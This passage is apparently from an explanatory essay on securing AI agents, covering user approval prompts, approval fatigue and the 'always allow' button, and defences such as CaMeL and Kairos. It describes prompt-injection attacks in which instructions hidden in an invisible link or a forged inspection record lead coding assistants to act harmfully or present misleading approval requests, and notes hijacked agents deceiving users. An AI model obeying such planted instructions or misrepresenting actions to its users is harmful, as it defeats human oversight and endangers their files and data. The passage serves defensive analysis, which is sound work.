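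Most of these designs ask the user when the rules don't settle a case. Commercial agents ask much more often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the products it reviewed rely heavily on users to approve actions, and that the only alternative is often a second model that users have little control over.

Claude Code's users approved nearly every request, but this is weak evidence that they trusted it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the job. A product that learns from these approvals could grant more access than anyone intended. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar danger in the "always allow" button, which saves the user from further questions but silently expands the agent's permissions.

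*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request for approval did not show what would happen (a few reports fall into both groups). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often users stopped a harmful action in time.

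An attacker can make the user's task even harder by hiding instructions. In Eykholt and colleagues' test of the fault-fixing assistant, a developer had to read a fault report and tag it before the assistant would start. The researchers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the developer saw a harmless report while the assistant also received the instructions. The product's team had argued that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

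Choi and colleagues defeated a later approval step. They submitted a harmful change to a software project, and its description contained a forged record showing that the agent had already inspected a harmless version. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all asked the user before accepting the change. But the explanation shown with the question relied on the forged record, so the change looked safe. A developer could have found the problem by reading the code, but they had given that work to the agent.

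*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that a hijacked agent was deceiving them. It also notes that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. "Send this file to this address" looks the same whether Bob or an attacker supplied the address.

CaMeL's labels could help with this. They show the interpreter that the address came from the shared notes, so ordinary code could write the question without the model and show Ines the exact address, its source and the file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect that data tracking could make human checks more effective. Ines might still press "yes" without reading, but she would be more likely to read one such question a day than a hundred requests to run commands.

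### Do strict limits remove what makes agents useful?

People want agents because agents can handle situations nobody planned for. An agent loses some of that ability if it isn't allowed to change its plan after reading an email, or to open a web page that nobody has stored. CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, the worst result for strict limits, and few customers would pay for an assistant that fails so often. If a vendor ships one anyway, users will probably turn the protection off.

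Looser limits can interfere much less with an agent's work. *Kairos*, which controls an agent's actions where they reach the rest of the system, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. On more open-ended tasks, it did almost as well as the unprotected agent when nobody was attacking, but under attack it completed 37.1% of them, against 55.5% for the unprotected agent. An attacker can also improve on the 2.7% success rate by trying again, whereas CaMeL rules out added steps altogether.

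How much a limit reduces an assistant's usefulness depends mostly on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for particular applications, where developers know which actions the work requires. A bank's assistant that answers questions about spending loses almost nothing if it can't open web pages. Meta's support assistant would have lost little from an address check.

An assistant that is supposed to run someone's whole digital life needs private data, reads what strangers write and acts on the result. Nobody has shown how to let an assistant do all three freely and still guarantee that it is safe. The vendor can offer stricter limits for sensitive work, as OpenAI does, or ask the user for approval at the few points where a mistake would be serious. If it does neither, the user's protection depends on how well the model resists attacks.
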